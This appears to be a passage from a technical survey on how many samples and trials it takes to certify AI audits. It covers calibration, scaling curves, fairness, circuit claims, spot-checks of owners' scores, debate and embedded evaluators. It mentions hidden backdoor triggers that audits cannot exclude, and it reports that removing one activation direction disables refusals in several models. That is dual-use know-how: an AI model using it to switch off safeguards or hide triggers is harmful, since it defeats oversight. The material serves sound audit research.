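| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.044 | 0.018 |

Developers usually report accuracy or the share of tasks solved on benchmarks like GSM8K and SWE-bench, so the accuracy floor is the relevant one for these results. The middle of the typical range is below that floor only for single MMLU subjects. Wang also uses the calibration floor instead of the accuracy floor for the 1,534 MMLU questions about professional law. The three models scored 72%, 68% and 68%, and Wang calls the difference noise because it is below a calibration floor of 0.175. The accuracy floor for that many questions is about 0.023.

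Wang also derives a "verification horizon", the model size beyond which the floor exceeds the error rate. Wang's main text gives a horizon of about 10⁷ parameters for MMLU, but the formula and its stated inputs give 14,000. A more serious problem is that Wang assumes the error rate is one over the square root of the number of parameters. Under that assumption, a model with 405 billion parameters would be wrong on about two questions in a million, but Llama-3.1-405B is wrong on 16% of MMLU. At a 16% error rate, the benchmark can measure calibration error to well within p.

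Two further theorems are worst-case results. One is that any method without true labels can misjudge the calibration error by at least ½ when L is 1 or more, because the same outputs are compatible with different truths. This applies whether a model grades itself or another model judges it. An auditor therefore needs some outside reason to trust the judge, but the theorem does not establish Wang's claim that self-evaluation gives "exactly zero information about calibration". In Wang's supporting experiment, the correlations between confidence and the size of the gap are mostly insignificant. But the reported p-values imply that some tests used only three or four bins, too few to reveal any but an extreme correlation.

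The other theorem concerns pipelines in which each model works on the output of the one before. If every component has smoothness constant L, the bound for K components grows as Lᴷ, so ten steps with L = 2 could need 1,024 times as many labels. Like the product of layer norms in a network, Lᴷ may be far above the constant of the whole pipeline, which determines how many of its final answers must be labelled. In Wang's test with two models, the estimated constant was 3.05, compared with 1.41 for a single model.

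### Certified scaling curves

A common way to raise accuracy is to generate several answers and keep the one that a scoring program rates highest. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, certify how accuracy changes with the number of answers generated. Let θₖ be the accuracy of the highest-scoring of k answers, averaged over a fixed list of M questions. The certificate is a band of half-width ε that contains all of θ₁, …, θ_K with probability 1 − δ. The band has to cover every point because users choose k after looking at the curve, and the highest of 64 estimates is high partly by chance.

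Up to logarithmic factors, the number of generated answers needed is

K/ε + min(M, 1/ε²) + s/ε².

Each term has a matching lower bound:

- **K/ε** covers rare answers with very high scores. If a wrong answer of this kind appears with probability 3ε/K per attempt, it turns up in nearly 3ε of all sets of K attempts and can shift θ_K by more than 2ε. Ruling it out is a detection problem like the rule of three.
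- **min(M, 1/ε²)** is the cost of telling the questions apart. The auditor has to visit most of them, or about 1/ε² if the list is longer than that.
- **s/ε²** is the usual cost of sampling noise. Here s adds up, along the curve, the variance that remains when the model answers the same question again. It can be as large as K/4.

Certifying all K points together takes less work than certifying each one separately, because neighbouring points share answers. The best of 64 answers is already among the first 48 three times in four. Asking every question on a fixed list in each round also helps, because it removes the variance that comes from differences between questions. At 64 attempts, that is about three quarters of the total, since the model nearly always gets some questions right and others wrong. Sarkar and Baichoo do this with two fresh runs per question, and use the disagreements between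 the runs to measure the remaining noise.

They tested the method on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with K = 64, ε = 1/32 and δ = 0.05. The value of s was 2.57, far below the worst case of 16, so the three terms were about 2,050, 100 and 2,630. Before generating any answers, they had fitted a formula with constants to earlier data:

N ≈ 2.16·KM + 15.13·K/ε + 12.88·s/ε².

The formula predicted that the audit would need 78,656 answers, and the audit used 79,133 on average over three runs. A fixed design based on exact binomial intervals would have needed 192,000. Halving ε would raise the predicted number to about 211,000, or 2.7 times as many, because only the formula's last term grows as 1/ε².

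The match within 0.6% was partly luck, since the uncertainty in s alone gave a range of roughly 69,000 to 89,000 answers. The prediction also used a value of s measured on 409,448 separate answers, five times as many as the audit used. The result therefore supports the cost law but does not show that an auditor could predict the number of answers needed from a small sample.

The saving disappears at coarse precision. With ε = 1/16, the method used more answers than its best competitor on all 185 stored test sets, because its first two rounds alone used too many. The certificate also covers only the listed questions. A claim about new questions from the same source needs on the order of K/ε² answers, or about 65,000 here before logarithmic factors.

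Small test sets give loose upper limits on the error rate even when the auditor chooses among only a few settings. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calculates that certifying a 2% error rate to within a factor of two takes 4,076 labelled examples when the auditor picks one of four settings. In a pilot with 96 examples and an observed error rate of 2.1%, the certified upper limit was 21.9%.

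### Small subgroups

A model can be well calibrated on average and badly calibrated for a minority. If a group makes up a share π of the population, a random sample of m people contains about πm of its members, so certifying calibration for the group takes 1/π times as many labels. The earlier example required 6,250 labels, so a 5% minority would require 125,000. A group defined by two independent traits, each shared by 5% of the population, would require 2.5 million.

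Wang applies this to ten demographic groups, each at least 5% of the population, and arrives at 1.25 million labels. Three public collections of chest X-rays contain only about 707,000, and Wang concludes that such an audit is infeasible. But the calculation multiplies by ten even though one random sample can cover all ten groups. A sample of 125,000 gives each group 6,250 labels, and requiring all ten certificates to hold at once adds only a logarithmic factor. An auditor who knows each person's group before labeling could instead take 6,250 from each, or 62,500 in total.

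Some groups are too small for any statistical certificate. If a lender refuses half of all applicants, refusing all four members of a group is weak evidence of bias, since chance alone would produce this one time in 16. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits for different group sizes and overall refusal rates. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a planted gap of 0.15 was certified in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members, and in about 95% when it had 120. For smaller groups, the paper recommends examining how the system reaches its decisions, including the features it uses.

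*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that building a model that is calibrated for many groups takes about 1/ε³ samples when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, and about 1/ε² when that number is fixed. Without groups, 1/ε² is enough because the developer can choose a model that always reports the overall average. An auditor doesn't have that option because they must assess the confidences the model already reports.

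### Fairness audits with chosen queries

Some fairness measures require no labels. Statistical parity, for example, compares how often a model gives a favourable output to different groups, so the auditor needs only the model's outputs. Estimating it to within ε by random sampling takes on the order of 1/ε² queries per group.

Knowing something about the model can reduce this number considerably. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose credit score is above an unknown cut-off. A binary search finds the cut-off to within a fraction ε of the applicants in about log₂(1/ε) queries, or seven for ε = 0.01. The auditor can then calculate each group's approval rate from unlabelled data about that group.

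Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, extend this idea to any known class of models. Their method, ALeBi, uses comparisons between members of different groups to learn only where the model treats the groups differently, without reconstructing the model. It needs at most about (D + log(1/δ))/ε queries, where D measures the complexity of the possible comparisons. If a second complexity measure, the inter-group star number, is finite, the query count grows only logarithmically in 1/ε. The star number describes how many comparisons a model in the class could change one at a time without affecting the others. Each such comparison could hide a separate disparity, so the auditor may have to check them individually.

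These bounds help only when the class is simple. If D is larger than about 1/ε, plain random sampling can need fewer queries, and D may be enormous for a large neural network. The guarantee also requires the model to belong to the assumed class. Ajarra and Basu give a version for cases where the owner alters some answers to hide a disparity. It tolerates random corruption with probability below one half, but it needs extra queries, and their number depends on the corruption rate.

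## Certifying claims about a model's internal mechanism

Failure rates, calibration errors and accuracy curves describe a model's outputs, but an auditor may also want to certify a claim about how the model produces them. This usually means changing something inside the model and observing the effect. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out how many such experiments a certificate needs.

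### Interventions and circuit claims

Transformers pass information between tokens through attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 144 heads. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A second prompt, called the donor, is the same except that Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John".

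To find out which heads carry the answer, the auditor runs the donor prompt and records the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last token. They then run the first prompt, replacing those heads' outputs with the recorded ones. The intervention succeeds if the model now gives "John" the higher probability.

A circuit claim is about how few heads are enough, for example that some set of at most three heads succeeds on more than 90% of prompt pairs. This example holds narrowly for GPT-2 small, where the best set of three succeeds on 90.5% of the pairs and no set of two exceeds 46.6%. The other heads may still be useful, because the rest of the network runs as usual during the intervention.

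### The information distance

Let θ be the model's actual mechanism, and let θ′ stand for any mechanism that would make the claim false. The auditor may have several kinds of trial to choose from, and spends a fraction wₐ of the trials on kind a. He and colleagues define the information distance as

D* = max over w, min over θ′, of Σ wₐ · KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)),

where Pₐ is the distribution of outcomes for that kind of trial and KL is the divergence from the two-hypothesis argument. D* is the average evidence per trial against the false mechanism that is hardest to rule out, when the auditor divides the trials in the best way.

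Suppose the auditor is sure to certify the claim eventually if the mechanism is θ, but has at most a probability δ of ever certifying it if the mechanism is θ′. The trials must then supply a total divergence of at least ln(1/δ) on average. For the hardest θ′ they supply at most D* each, so the average number of trials is at least

ln(1/δ) / D*.

If D* is zero, the auditor certifies the claim with probability at most δ, however many trials they run. They could do as well by ignoring the data and certifying at random with probability δ.

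For one set of heads and a threshold of 90%, the nearest false mechanism has a success rate of exactly 0.90. If the true rate is μ, then

D* = μ·ln(μ/0.90) + (1 − μ)·ln((1 − μ)/0.10).

At μ = 0.95, D* is 0.0167, so with δ = 0.05 the auditor needs at least ln(20)/0.0167, or about 180 trials. At μ = 0.91, D* is 0.00057 and the minimum is about 5,200 trials, and at μ = 0.901 the minimum is about 538,000. For a small margin m, D* is close to m²/(2 × 0.90 × 0.10), so halving the margin roughly quadruples the minimum number of trials.

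### A test that can stop at any time

An auditor who knew that the true rate was 0.95 could come close to the minimum by keeping a running score that starts at 1. Each success multiplies the score by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. The auditor certifies the claim when the score reaches 1/δ = 20. The logarithm of the score grows by an average of D* = 0.0167 per trial.

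If the true rate is 0.90 or less, the expected score never exceeds 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check the score after every trial and stop once it is high enough, which the fixed-size tests for failure rates do not allow.

Real auditors don't know the true rate, so He and colleagues average over many possible values, which takes extra trials. They prove that the extra trials become negligible as δ approaches zero, but only slowly. In one simulation with four candidates, the average number of trials was 4.65 times the minimum at 95% confidence and still 1.62 times the minimum when δ was about 10⁻¹³.

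*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) had already applied tests of this kind to the score of a single, given circuit. Estimating this score to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 trials by Hoeffding's formula, if the auditor fixes the number of trials in advance. The simplest test that lets the auditor check the results constantly takes about 139,000. In Asiaee's experiments, a version based on a running score needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials.

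### Finding a circuit and ruling out smaller ones

An auditor rarely knows in advance which attention heads to test, so researchers often try many sets on the same batch of prompts and report the best one, which may have scored highest partly by luck. He et al. tested this practice on six GPT-2 models. With 100 prompts, it accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point, and with 2,000 prompts it still accepted 16%.

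Their own test needs only one witness, a set that clears the threshold. Any search method may propose sets, but a set's score counts only trials made after it was proposed. The jth set proposed gets a weight of 1/(j(j + 1)), so the first gets 1/2, the second gets 1/6, and the weights never add up to more than 1. The auditor certifies the claim when the weighted sum of the scores reaches 1/δ. If the tenth set is the one that clears the threshold, its score must be 110 times as high as if it had been the only candidate, which raises the required natural logarithm of the score from 3 to 7.7. Giving equal weights to all 10²⁶ possible sets, the largest number in any of the audits, would add about 60 to the logarithm instead of 4.7.

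Proving that no smaller set is enough takes far more trials, because the auditor has to rule out every one. Most sets almost always fail, and two failures in a row are enough to reject a success rate of 90%, since a set that succeeded at least that often would fail twice in a row with a probability of at most 1%. The auditor needs no correction for testing thousands of sets, because if the claim is false, at least one set reaches 90%, and the auditor can go wrong only by rejecting that set. Ruling out all pairs of heads took between 110,000 and 330,000 trials per model. A model with 336 heads has about 6.3 million sets of three, so ruling those out would take at least 12.5 million trials.

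### Identical behaviour, different mechanisms

The auditor's access can make D* zero even when the claim is true by a wide margin. He and colleagues show this with integrated information, written φ. Roughly, φ measures how much of a system's influence over its own past and next states would be lost if the system were cut in the least damaging way. A contested theory identifies φ with consciousness, but here it is only an example of a property that depends on mechanism.

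One of their systems has four units that feed into one another. Each unit computes, with some errors, whether an odd number of the other three are on. After two steps, the starting state of every unit except the first has entered the first unit's calculation twice and cancelled out, so the first unit shows its own starting state, with random errors. A simple chain in which each unit copies the one before it can have exactly the same error rate. In both systems the output matches the input 57.8% of the time, but φ is 0.28 bits for the first system and zero for the chain.

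Setting the input and reading the output two steps later cannot distinguish the two systems, however many trials are run. Recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The match holds only for the two-step delay, and reading the same unit of the first system after one step would break it.

Incomplete internal access can leave a similar gap. In one configuration of a four-unit network with one unit unrecorded, the same one-step recordings are compatible with any φ from 0 to 1.13 bits, and the largest possible value for four units is 1.21 bits.

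Trained language models also reach similar accuracy with different circuits. Pythia-160m is a small research model that its developers trained ten times, changing only the random seed. All ten versions complete sentences like the one about Mary and John correctly 91% to 99% of the time. At the 90% threshold, the answer depends on exactly one head in two versions, two heads in four versions and three heads in three versions. In the remaining version, the smallest set the search found has five heads. An auditor could not have told from accuracy alone which version had which circuit.

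### Quantities that jump

Circuit size is a whole number, so a slight change in a model can shift it by a whole head. Suppose the best set of three heads succeeds 90.1% of the time in one model and 99% of the time in another, and no smaller set reaches 90%. Both models have a circuit size of three, so both satisfy the claim "fewer than four" by a full head. Certifying that claim takes at least 538,000 trials for the first model and 42 for the second, because the number of trials depends on how far the success rate is from 90%, the threshold at which the circuit size would change.

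Integrated information (φ) jumps too, because its definition selects the cut that destroys the least information per severed connection but reports the total information that cut destroys. In one network, a cut through three connections can tie with a cut through ten on information destroyed per connection. Their totals then differ by a factor of 10/3, so a tiny change in the network that switches the selected cut moves φ between about 0.27 and 0.89 bits.

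On the high side of this jump, φ exceeds 0.5 by about 0.39 bits, however close the network is to the jump. But the number of trials needed to certify this grows as the inverse square of the network's distance from the jump. When He and colleagues reduced that distance by a factor of 64 in simulations, the median number of trials rose from 24,000 to 176 million, while the margin in φ fell only from 0.43 to 0.39 bits.

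This makes it hard to plan how many trials to run for a large group of models. If success rates are spread evenly around the threshold, the share of models within a distance m of it is proportional to m. The number of trials needed grows as 1/m², so the share of models that need more than u trials falls only as 1/√u. Quadrupling the number of trials allowed per model therefore at best halves the share of claims left unresolved. Among 1,199 true claims about the Pythia models, the hardest 1% accounted for 54% of the total minimum number of trials.

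### Live audits of seven language models

He and colleagues then audited seven openly available chat models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. For each of 16 combinations of model and task, they used a search to find candidate sets of heads and a pilot study to estimate the sets' success rates. They recorded each claim and its predicted number of trials before the first live trial, and drew a new prompt pair for every trial.

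They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and 45,329 trials each. Every certified set also cleared its threshold on a separate sample. The other three claims all concerned a 98% threshold in the smallest model, where the leading sets succeeded 98.04% to 98.10% of the time. Certifying a claim at those rates requires at least roughly 115,000 to 730,000 trials, and the budget was 200,000.

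The table shows six of the audits at the 90% threshold. The minimum for the success rate on the separate sample is ln(20)/D*. This minimum applies to the average over many audits, so a single audit can fall below it.

| Model and task | Success rate | Minimum, roughly | Predicted trials | Actual trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, capitals | 98.3% | 53 | 140 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, names | 97.2% | 76 | 162 | 201 |
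| Qwen2.5 1.5B, names | 94.0% | 290 | 374 | 532 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, multiple choice | 92.5% | 800 | 3,053 | 11,794 |
| Granite 3.1 2B, names | 92.3% | 950 | 3,836 | 1,944 |
| SmolLM2 360M, capitals | 90.7% | 11,000 | 15,414 | 14,093 |

The actual number was within a factor of two of the prediction for 85% of the 220 certificates and within a factor of three for 95%. It fell inside the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certificates, so the ranges were slightly too wide. The median audit used three times the minimum.

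These predictions relied on a lot of earlier work. The pilot usually tested each leading set on 4,000 prompt pairs, more than most of the certificates later used. The searches and pilots together took about eight million interventions, compared with 335,000 for the certificates, although each search or pilot intervention needed less computation because it reused stored activations.

### Circuit claims and safety

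A certified circuit claim covers one task, one source of prompts and one kind of intervention. Asiaee points out that changing the interventions changes the claim, even for the same circuit. An explanation that holds when the auditor swaps a tenth of its internal variables may fail when the auditor swaps half.

Such a certificate also does not rule out a hidden harmful mechanism. If a secret phrase that triggers dangerous behaviour never appears in the trials, D* is zero for the claim that no such trigger exists. Many safety claims are of the kind that is hard to certify, namely that no component does something harmful. The auditor can only rule out the candidates on their list, and a harmful mechanism may take a form that is not on it.

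Earlier research had found that a model's refusals often depend on a single direction in its internal activations. He and colleagues audited this safety mechanism in five models that normally refuse 65% to 91% of harmful requests. For each model, they certified that there is a direction whose removal makes the model refuse fewer than 10% of harmful requests. This took 120 to 200 trials per model. With that direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 harmful requests.

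This certifies a weakness, since anyone who can edit the activations can turn refusals off. The certificate doesn't show that the resulting answers would help an attacker, because the test only looked for refusal phrases in the first 12 tokens. It is also little evidence of how safe the unaltered model is. SmolLM2 360M received the same certificate after 120 trials, although it refuses only 6% of harmful requests when unaltered.

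### Checking explanations from outside

Companies that keep their models private may offer explanations instead of internal access. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that the model rejects nearly everyone with similar income and debts. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many cases an auditor needs to see to check such explanations, given only randomly drawn applicants with their decisions and explanations.

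In this framework, each explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the model there. An explanation is bad if the rule disagrees with the model for at least a fraction γ of the people in the region. The auditor wants to estimate the share of bad explanations to within ε, and may also misjudge γ by a fraction ε.

To test an explanation, the auditor needs other applicants who fall in the same region. If the smallest region contains a fraction λ of all applicants, the number of cases that is enough is, up to logarithmic factors,

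1/ε² + 1/(λγ²ε²).

The matching lower bound grows almost as fast as 1/λ. Pooling weak evidence from many regions does not avoid this bound, because Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct models for which fewer than about 1/ε cases in a region provide no evidence about whether the region's explanation is bad.

The regions can be extremely small when the model uses many features. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label. Any linear rule on a ball around a point on the outer sphere either is wrong at least a sixth of the time or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, which is less than one case in a billion with 20 features. For regions covering 3^(1−d) of the data and ε = 0.01, the constants in the proof give a minimum of only about 84,000 cases with 20 features, but about 10⁴⁰ with 100.

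The spheres are an artificial example. The paper argues that popular explanation methods for images also use tiny regions, but it relies on published illustrations rather than measurements. It accepts that explanations for simpler tables of data can be auditable. A later theoretical paper, *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026), supports the negative result for explanations that assign one label to a whole region. In that paper's setting, the number of cases needed becomes large when many points lie outside one another's regions.

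An explanation that passes the audit may still be useless. If its region contains only the applicant, the rule is perfectly accurate but explains nothing. Explanations that the auditor can trust, however, can save work. According to *XAudit* (2022), the theoretical saving varies greatly with the type of explanation, but in experiments every type considerably reduced the average number of queries needed to audit a model. The paper leaves incorrect explanations to future work.

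The factor 1/λ arises because the auditor has to wait for applicants to land in the right region by chance. An auditor who could submit realistic inputs from a chosen region would avoid that wait. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that checking explanations in high dimensions requires a third party with more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or training data.

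## Auditing with the help of an untrusted model owner

An auditor can leave most of the testing to the model's owner without trusting the owner. The owner scores a large number of answers, and the auditor rechecks a few at random. If the owner's average is far from the truth, many of the scores must be wrong, so a few checks will probably find one. Complexity theorists call this an interactive proof, in which a prover (here the owner) tries to convince a weaker verifier (the auditor) that a claim is true. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) works out how much testing this saves the auditor.

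### The gap between true and false claims

Suppose an owner claims that a model gets 40% of a certain kind of question wrong. No realistic sample can tell a true rate of 40% from one of 40.001%, so the auditor sets two distances, r and R. The auditor must accept the claim, with high probability, if the true rate is within r of the claimed one, and must reject it if the true rate is more than R away. In between, either decision is acceptable. The gap is

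g = R − r.

With r = 0.01 and R = 0.02, the auditor must accept if the true rate is between 39% and 41% and must reject if it is below 38% or above 42%, so g = 0.01.

Without the owner's help, the auditor would have to estimate the rate to within g/2. This takes on the order of 1/g² evaluations, each of which involves running the model on one input and scoring the answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a gap of g = 0.01 requires about 74,000 evaluations at 95% confidence.

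### Spot-checking the owner's scores

The simplest protocol has four steps:

1. The auditor draws m random inputs, on the order of 1/g², and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on every input, scores each answer as 1 (wrong) or 0 (right), and returns all m scores.
3. The auditor rejects the claim if the average of these scores is more than r + g/4 from the claimed rate.
4. The auditor picks on the order of 1/g of the inputs at random, runs the model on them and scores the answers. If any score differs from the owner's, the auditor rejects the claim. Otherwise the auditor accepts it.

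Suppose the claim is false because the true error rate is above 42%. If m is large enough, the share of wrong answers in the sample is almost certainly within g/4 of the true rate, which puts that share above 41.75%. To pass step 3, the owner must report an average of at most 41.25%. The owner therefore has to mark more than 0.5% of the sampled answers as right when they are wrong, so each random check has at least a 0.5% chance of finding a falsely marked answer.

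In general, more than a fraction g/2 of the scores must be false, so the chance that q checks miss them all is at most (1 − g/2)^q, or about e^(−qg/2). The owner cannot place the false scores to avoid the checks, because the auditor chooses the checks only after receiving all the scores.

Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 requires the owner to run 10,000 evaluations and the auditor to run 100. The figures in the table include the constants and allow a 2.5% chance of an unrepresentative sample and a 2.5% chance of missing every false score, so a false claim passes at most 5% of the time.

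| Gap g | Auditor without help | Owner | Auditor with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 738 | 3,506 | 74 |
| 0.01 | 73,778 | 350,562 | 738 |
| 0.001 | 7.4 million | 35 million | 7,378 |

With the owner's help, making the gap ten times smaller multiplies the auditor's evaluations by 10 instead of 100. If people grade the answers at 30 seconds each, a gap of 0.01 takes the auditor about six hours of grading instead of 615. The owner needs about 2,900 hours, because its sample has to be accurate enough to leave room for detecting false scores.

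The owner's scores reduce the work of auditing because they turn an estimation problem into a detection problem. An honest owner's scores contain no mismatches, so a single mismatch is enough to reject the claim, just as a single failure disproves the claim that a model never fails.

For the same reason, the owner's help saves little when the claim is about a rare failure. Checking a claim that a model never fails is already a detection problem, so rechecking the owner's scores would take about as many evaluations as the zero-failure test. For a small but nonzero rate p, the auditor needs on the order of p/g² evaluations without help and 1/g with it, a reduction by a factor of about p/g. For a harm rate of 0.001 and a gap of 0.0001, help would reduce the number of evaluations by a factor of only about ten.

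### Lower bounds on the auditor's work

Couteau and colleagues prove that the number of evaluations the auditor needs must grow at least as fast as 1/g. Their proof starts with a model that the auditor should barely accept and changes its scores on a random fraction 1.5g of the inputs, so that the auditor should now reject it. A dishonest owner can behave as an honest one would have before the change. The auditor can then detect the change only by evaluating the model on a changed input, which takes on the order of 1/g evaluations. The constant in the proof is small, so for g = 0.01 and two-thirds confidence the bound requires only six evaluations, but its growth rate matches that of spot-checking.

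Together, the auditor and the model owner need on the order of 1/g² evaluations. If fewer were enough, an auditor could perform both roles alone and estimate a mid-range rate with fewer queries than the two-hypothesis argument requires. Any protocol that uses this few evaluations must also sometimes reject a true claim, because a random sample can be unrepresentative.

### Real inputs and generated inputs

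Even with the owner's help, the auditor has to collect all 350,000 inputs in step 1, because an owner who chose them could pick easy ones.

When the inputs come from the world, such as requests from real users, Couteau and colleagues prove that under any protocol the auditor needs on the order of 1/g² fresh inputs if the rates are well away from 0 and 1. The proof uses inputs that anyone can easily score, so the only unknown is how often each kind occurs. A dishonest owner can respond as though the frequencies were acceptable, which leaves the auditor's own inputs as the only evidence against the claim. For g = 0.01 and rates near one half, the theorem implies that the auditor needs about 1,000 inputs for 95% confidence. Spot-checking is therefore most useful when inputs are easy to collect and answers are hard to grade.

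The auditor can avoid collecting the inputs if both parties share a generator, a program that turns a random number into a test input. The auditor sends a short seed that determines the whole sample. The owner generates and scores every input, while the auditor generates only the ones it rechecks, which number on the order of 1/g.

Several auditors can also share one sample. The parties fix the model, the generator and the scoring rules, and then seed the generator from a public event such as a lottery draw, so the owner cannot prepare the model for those inputs. The owner runs the model on the sample once, and each auditor rechecks a different random selection. By the paper's formula, a sample large enough for 100 criteria has about 720,000 inputs, only twice as many as for one criterion. If each criterion requires its own human judgments, the owner has to pay for each set.

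Many audit criteria reduce to a few rates of this kind. Measuring accuracy requires one, checking whether a model is well calibrated within one range of confidences requires two, and checking statistical parity requires four.

A certificate based on generated inputs does not automatically apply to real ones. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most 0.01, the rate in real use can differ from the rate on generated inputs by up to 0.01, in addition to the certificate's own error. The difference can be much larger within a small group. For a group that makes up 5% of the generated inputs, the same distance allows the group's rate to differ by as much as 50 percentage points. The protocol does not measure the distance, and measuring it may take a large sample.

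### When the two parties grade differently

In step 4, the auditor rejects the claim at the first mismatch. This is too strict when honest graders can disagree, as they easily can about whether an answer is harmful. Couteau and colleagues therefore study owners and auditors who use different scoring rules, with an average disagreement of at most u.

The auditor now counts mismatches and rejects the claim if there are too many. The mismatch rate is at most about u if the owner is honest and at least about g − u if the claim is false. The protocol works only if u is less than g/2, so for a gap g of 0.01, the parties must disagree on fewer than 0.5% of yes-or-no judgments.

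The number of evaluations grows as 1/(g − 2u)² for the owner and g/(g − 2u)² for the auditor. If g is 0.01 and the parties disagree on 0.4% of answers (u = 0.004), the auditor needs 2,500 evaluations, ignoring constant factors, compared with 100 if they never disagree. With the constants in the proof, the auditor needs about 330,000 evaluations at 95% confidence, although a tighter analysis would probably reduce this number. An auditor working without help would need 74,000 to measure the rate by their own scoring rule. The certificate covers the average under the owner's scoring rule, and the auditor has to assume that disagreement stays within the limit.

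Numerical ratings are easier to audit when the graders always give similar scores. In one example, two graders never differ by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of the protocol that ignores differences of that size needs about 20 times fewer evaluations by the auditor.

In the main protocol for differing graders, the owner reports total scores instead of individual ones, first for the whole sample and then for each half. The auditor picks one half at random and asks the owner to split it again, repeating this until a single input remains. For 350,000 inputs, this takes at most 19 splits. If the first total is wrong, the chance of ending at a mismatch is at least as large as the error in the average.

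### Debate as delegated verification

Random checks work on averages because a false average must be wrong in many places. But a long argument can fail because of one false step, and checking a few hundred random steps out of a million would probably miss it. Debate proposals add a second AI model that tries to find the false step.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models argue for opposing answers while a human judge decides which has made the better case. In theory, a judge who can follow only short computations can then decide any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, even if the computation takes extremely long. But this result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, as Chen, Kalai and Xi point out in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026).

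Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed that assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their protocols, the model that defends the correct answer needs little more computation than it would take to find that answer. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the computation is. For example, people could check a whole legal contract by judging a small, fixed number of its sentences. In the simplest case, one model writes out all the steps, the other flags a step as wrong, and a human judges only that step. The results also hold when human judgments vary randomly.

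The same idea could reduce the auditor's work in a spot-check. Suppose a rival scores the same 350,000 answers as the owner and points to one false score. The auditor then rechecks one answer instead of 738. This does not contradict the lower bound of 1/g, which applies when only the owner helps the auditor. But the rival has to do as much work as the owner. Also, if honest graders sometimes disagree, a rival could nearly always find a score to dispute, even when the owner's average is right.

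A dishonest debater may also construct an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. If the honest debater cannot find the flaw, the judge has no specific step to check. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a newer protocol that lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as the opponent uses, but only under additional assumptions about the stability of the argument.

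Chen and colleagues drop the second model and design efficient proofs in which the verifier questions a single prover. According to Couteau and colleagues, these proofs tolerate a small fraction of wrong human judgments. Both these proofs and the debate protocols verify the result of a computation, whereas spot-checking verifies a rate over a distribution of inputs.

### What outside evaluators could see in late 2026

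A spot-check requires an auditor who can run the same model as the owner, a model that stays fixed during the audit, and checks that the owner cannot predict. Some outside evaluators could already run the owner's model in early 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. This access included the raw chains of thought, the text that a model writes while reasoning toward an answer.

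Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Its stated reason is that some safety evidence is too sensitive to publish, so evaluators should examine it and report their conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

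OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ between them. METR's assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to OpenAI's description as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Within that run, METR would set its own priorities and could sample from relevant checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training.

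Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes the nonprofit research lab's six weeks of access to a few models, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The lab calls the arrangement "not comparable" to employee-level access.

Those transcripts would be enough for a limited spot-check. If Transluce rechecked 300 randomly chosen scores from one of OpenAI's evaluations and found none wrong, it could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the scores are wrong. For yes-or-no scores, the reported average would then be off by less than one percentage point. Transluce would have to draw the 300 itself from the complete set, because OpenAI could leave wrong scores out of a sample it selected.

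The assumption of a fixed model is harder to satisfy. Couteau and colleagues note that any change to the model requires a new certificate, and their proofs don't cover an owner who changes the model after learning the audit set. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint misses dangers that arise earlier, while a company is training a model or using it internally. A certificate for the released version would not cover those earlier versions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's pilot with OpenAI, which places six people inside the company for four months to examine training, evaluations and internal use. One of the pilot's questions is whether training gives models an incentive to undermine human control, which no single failure rate can answer.

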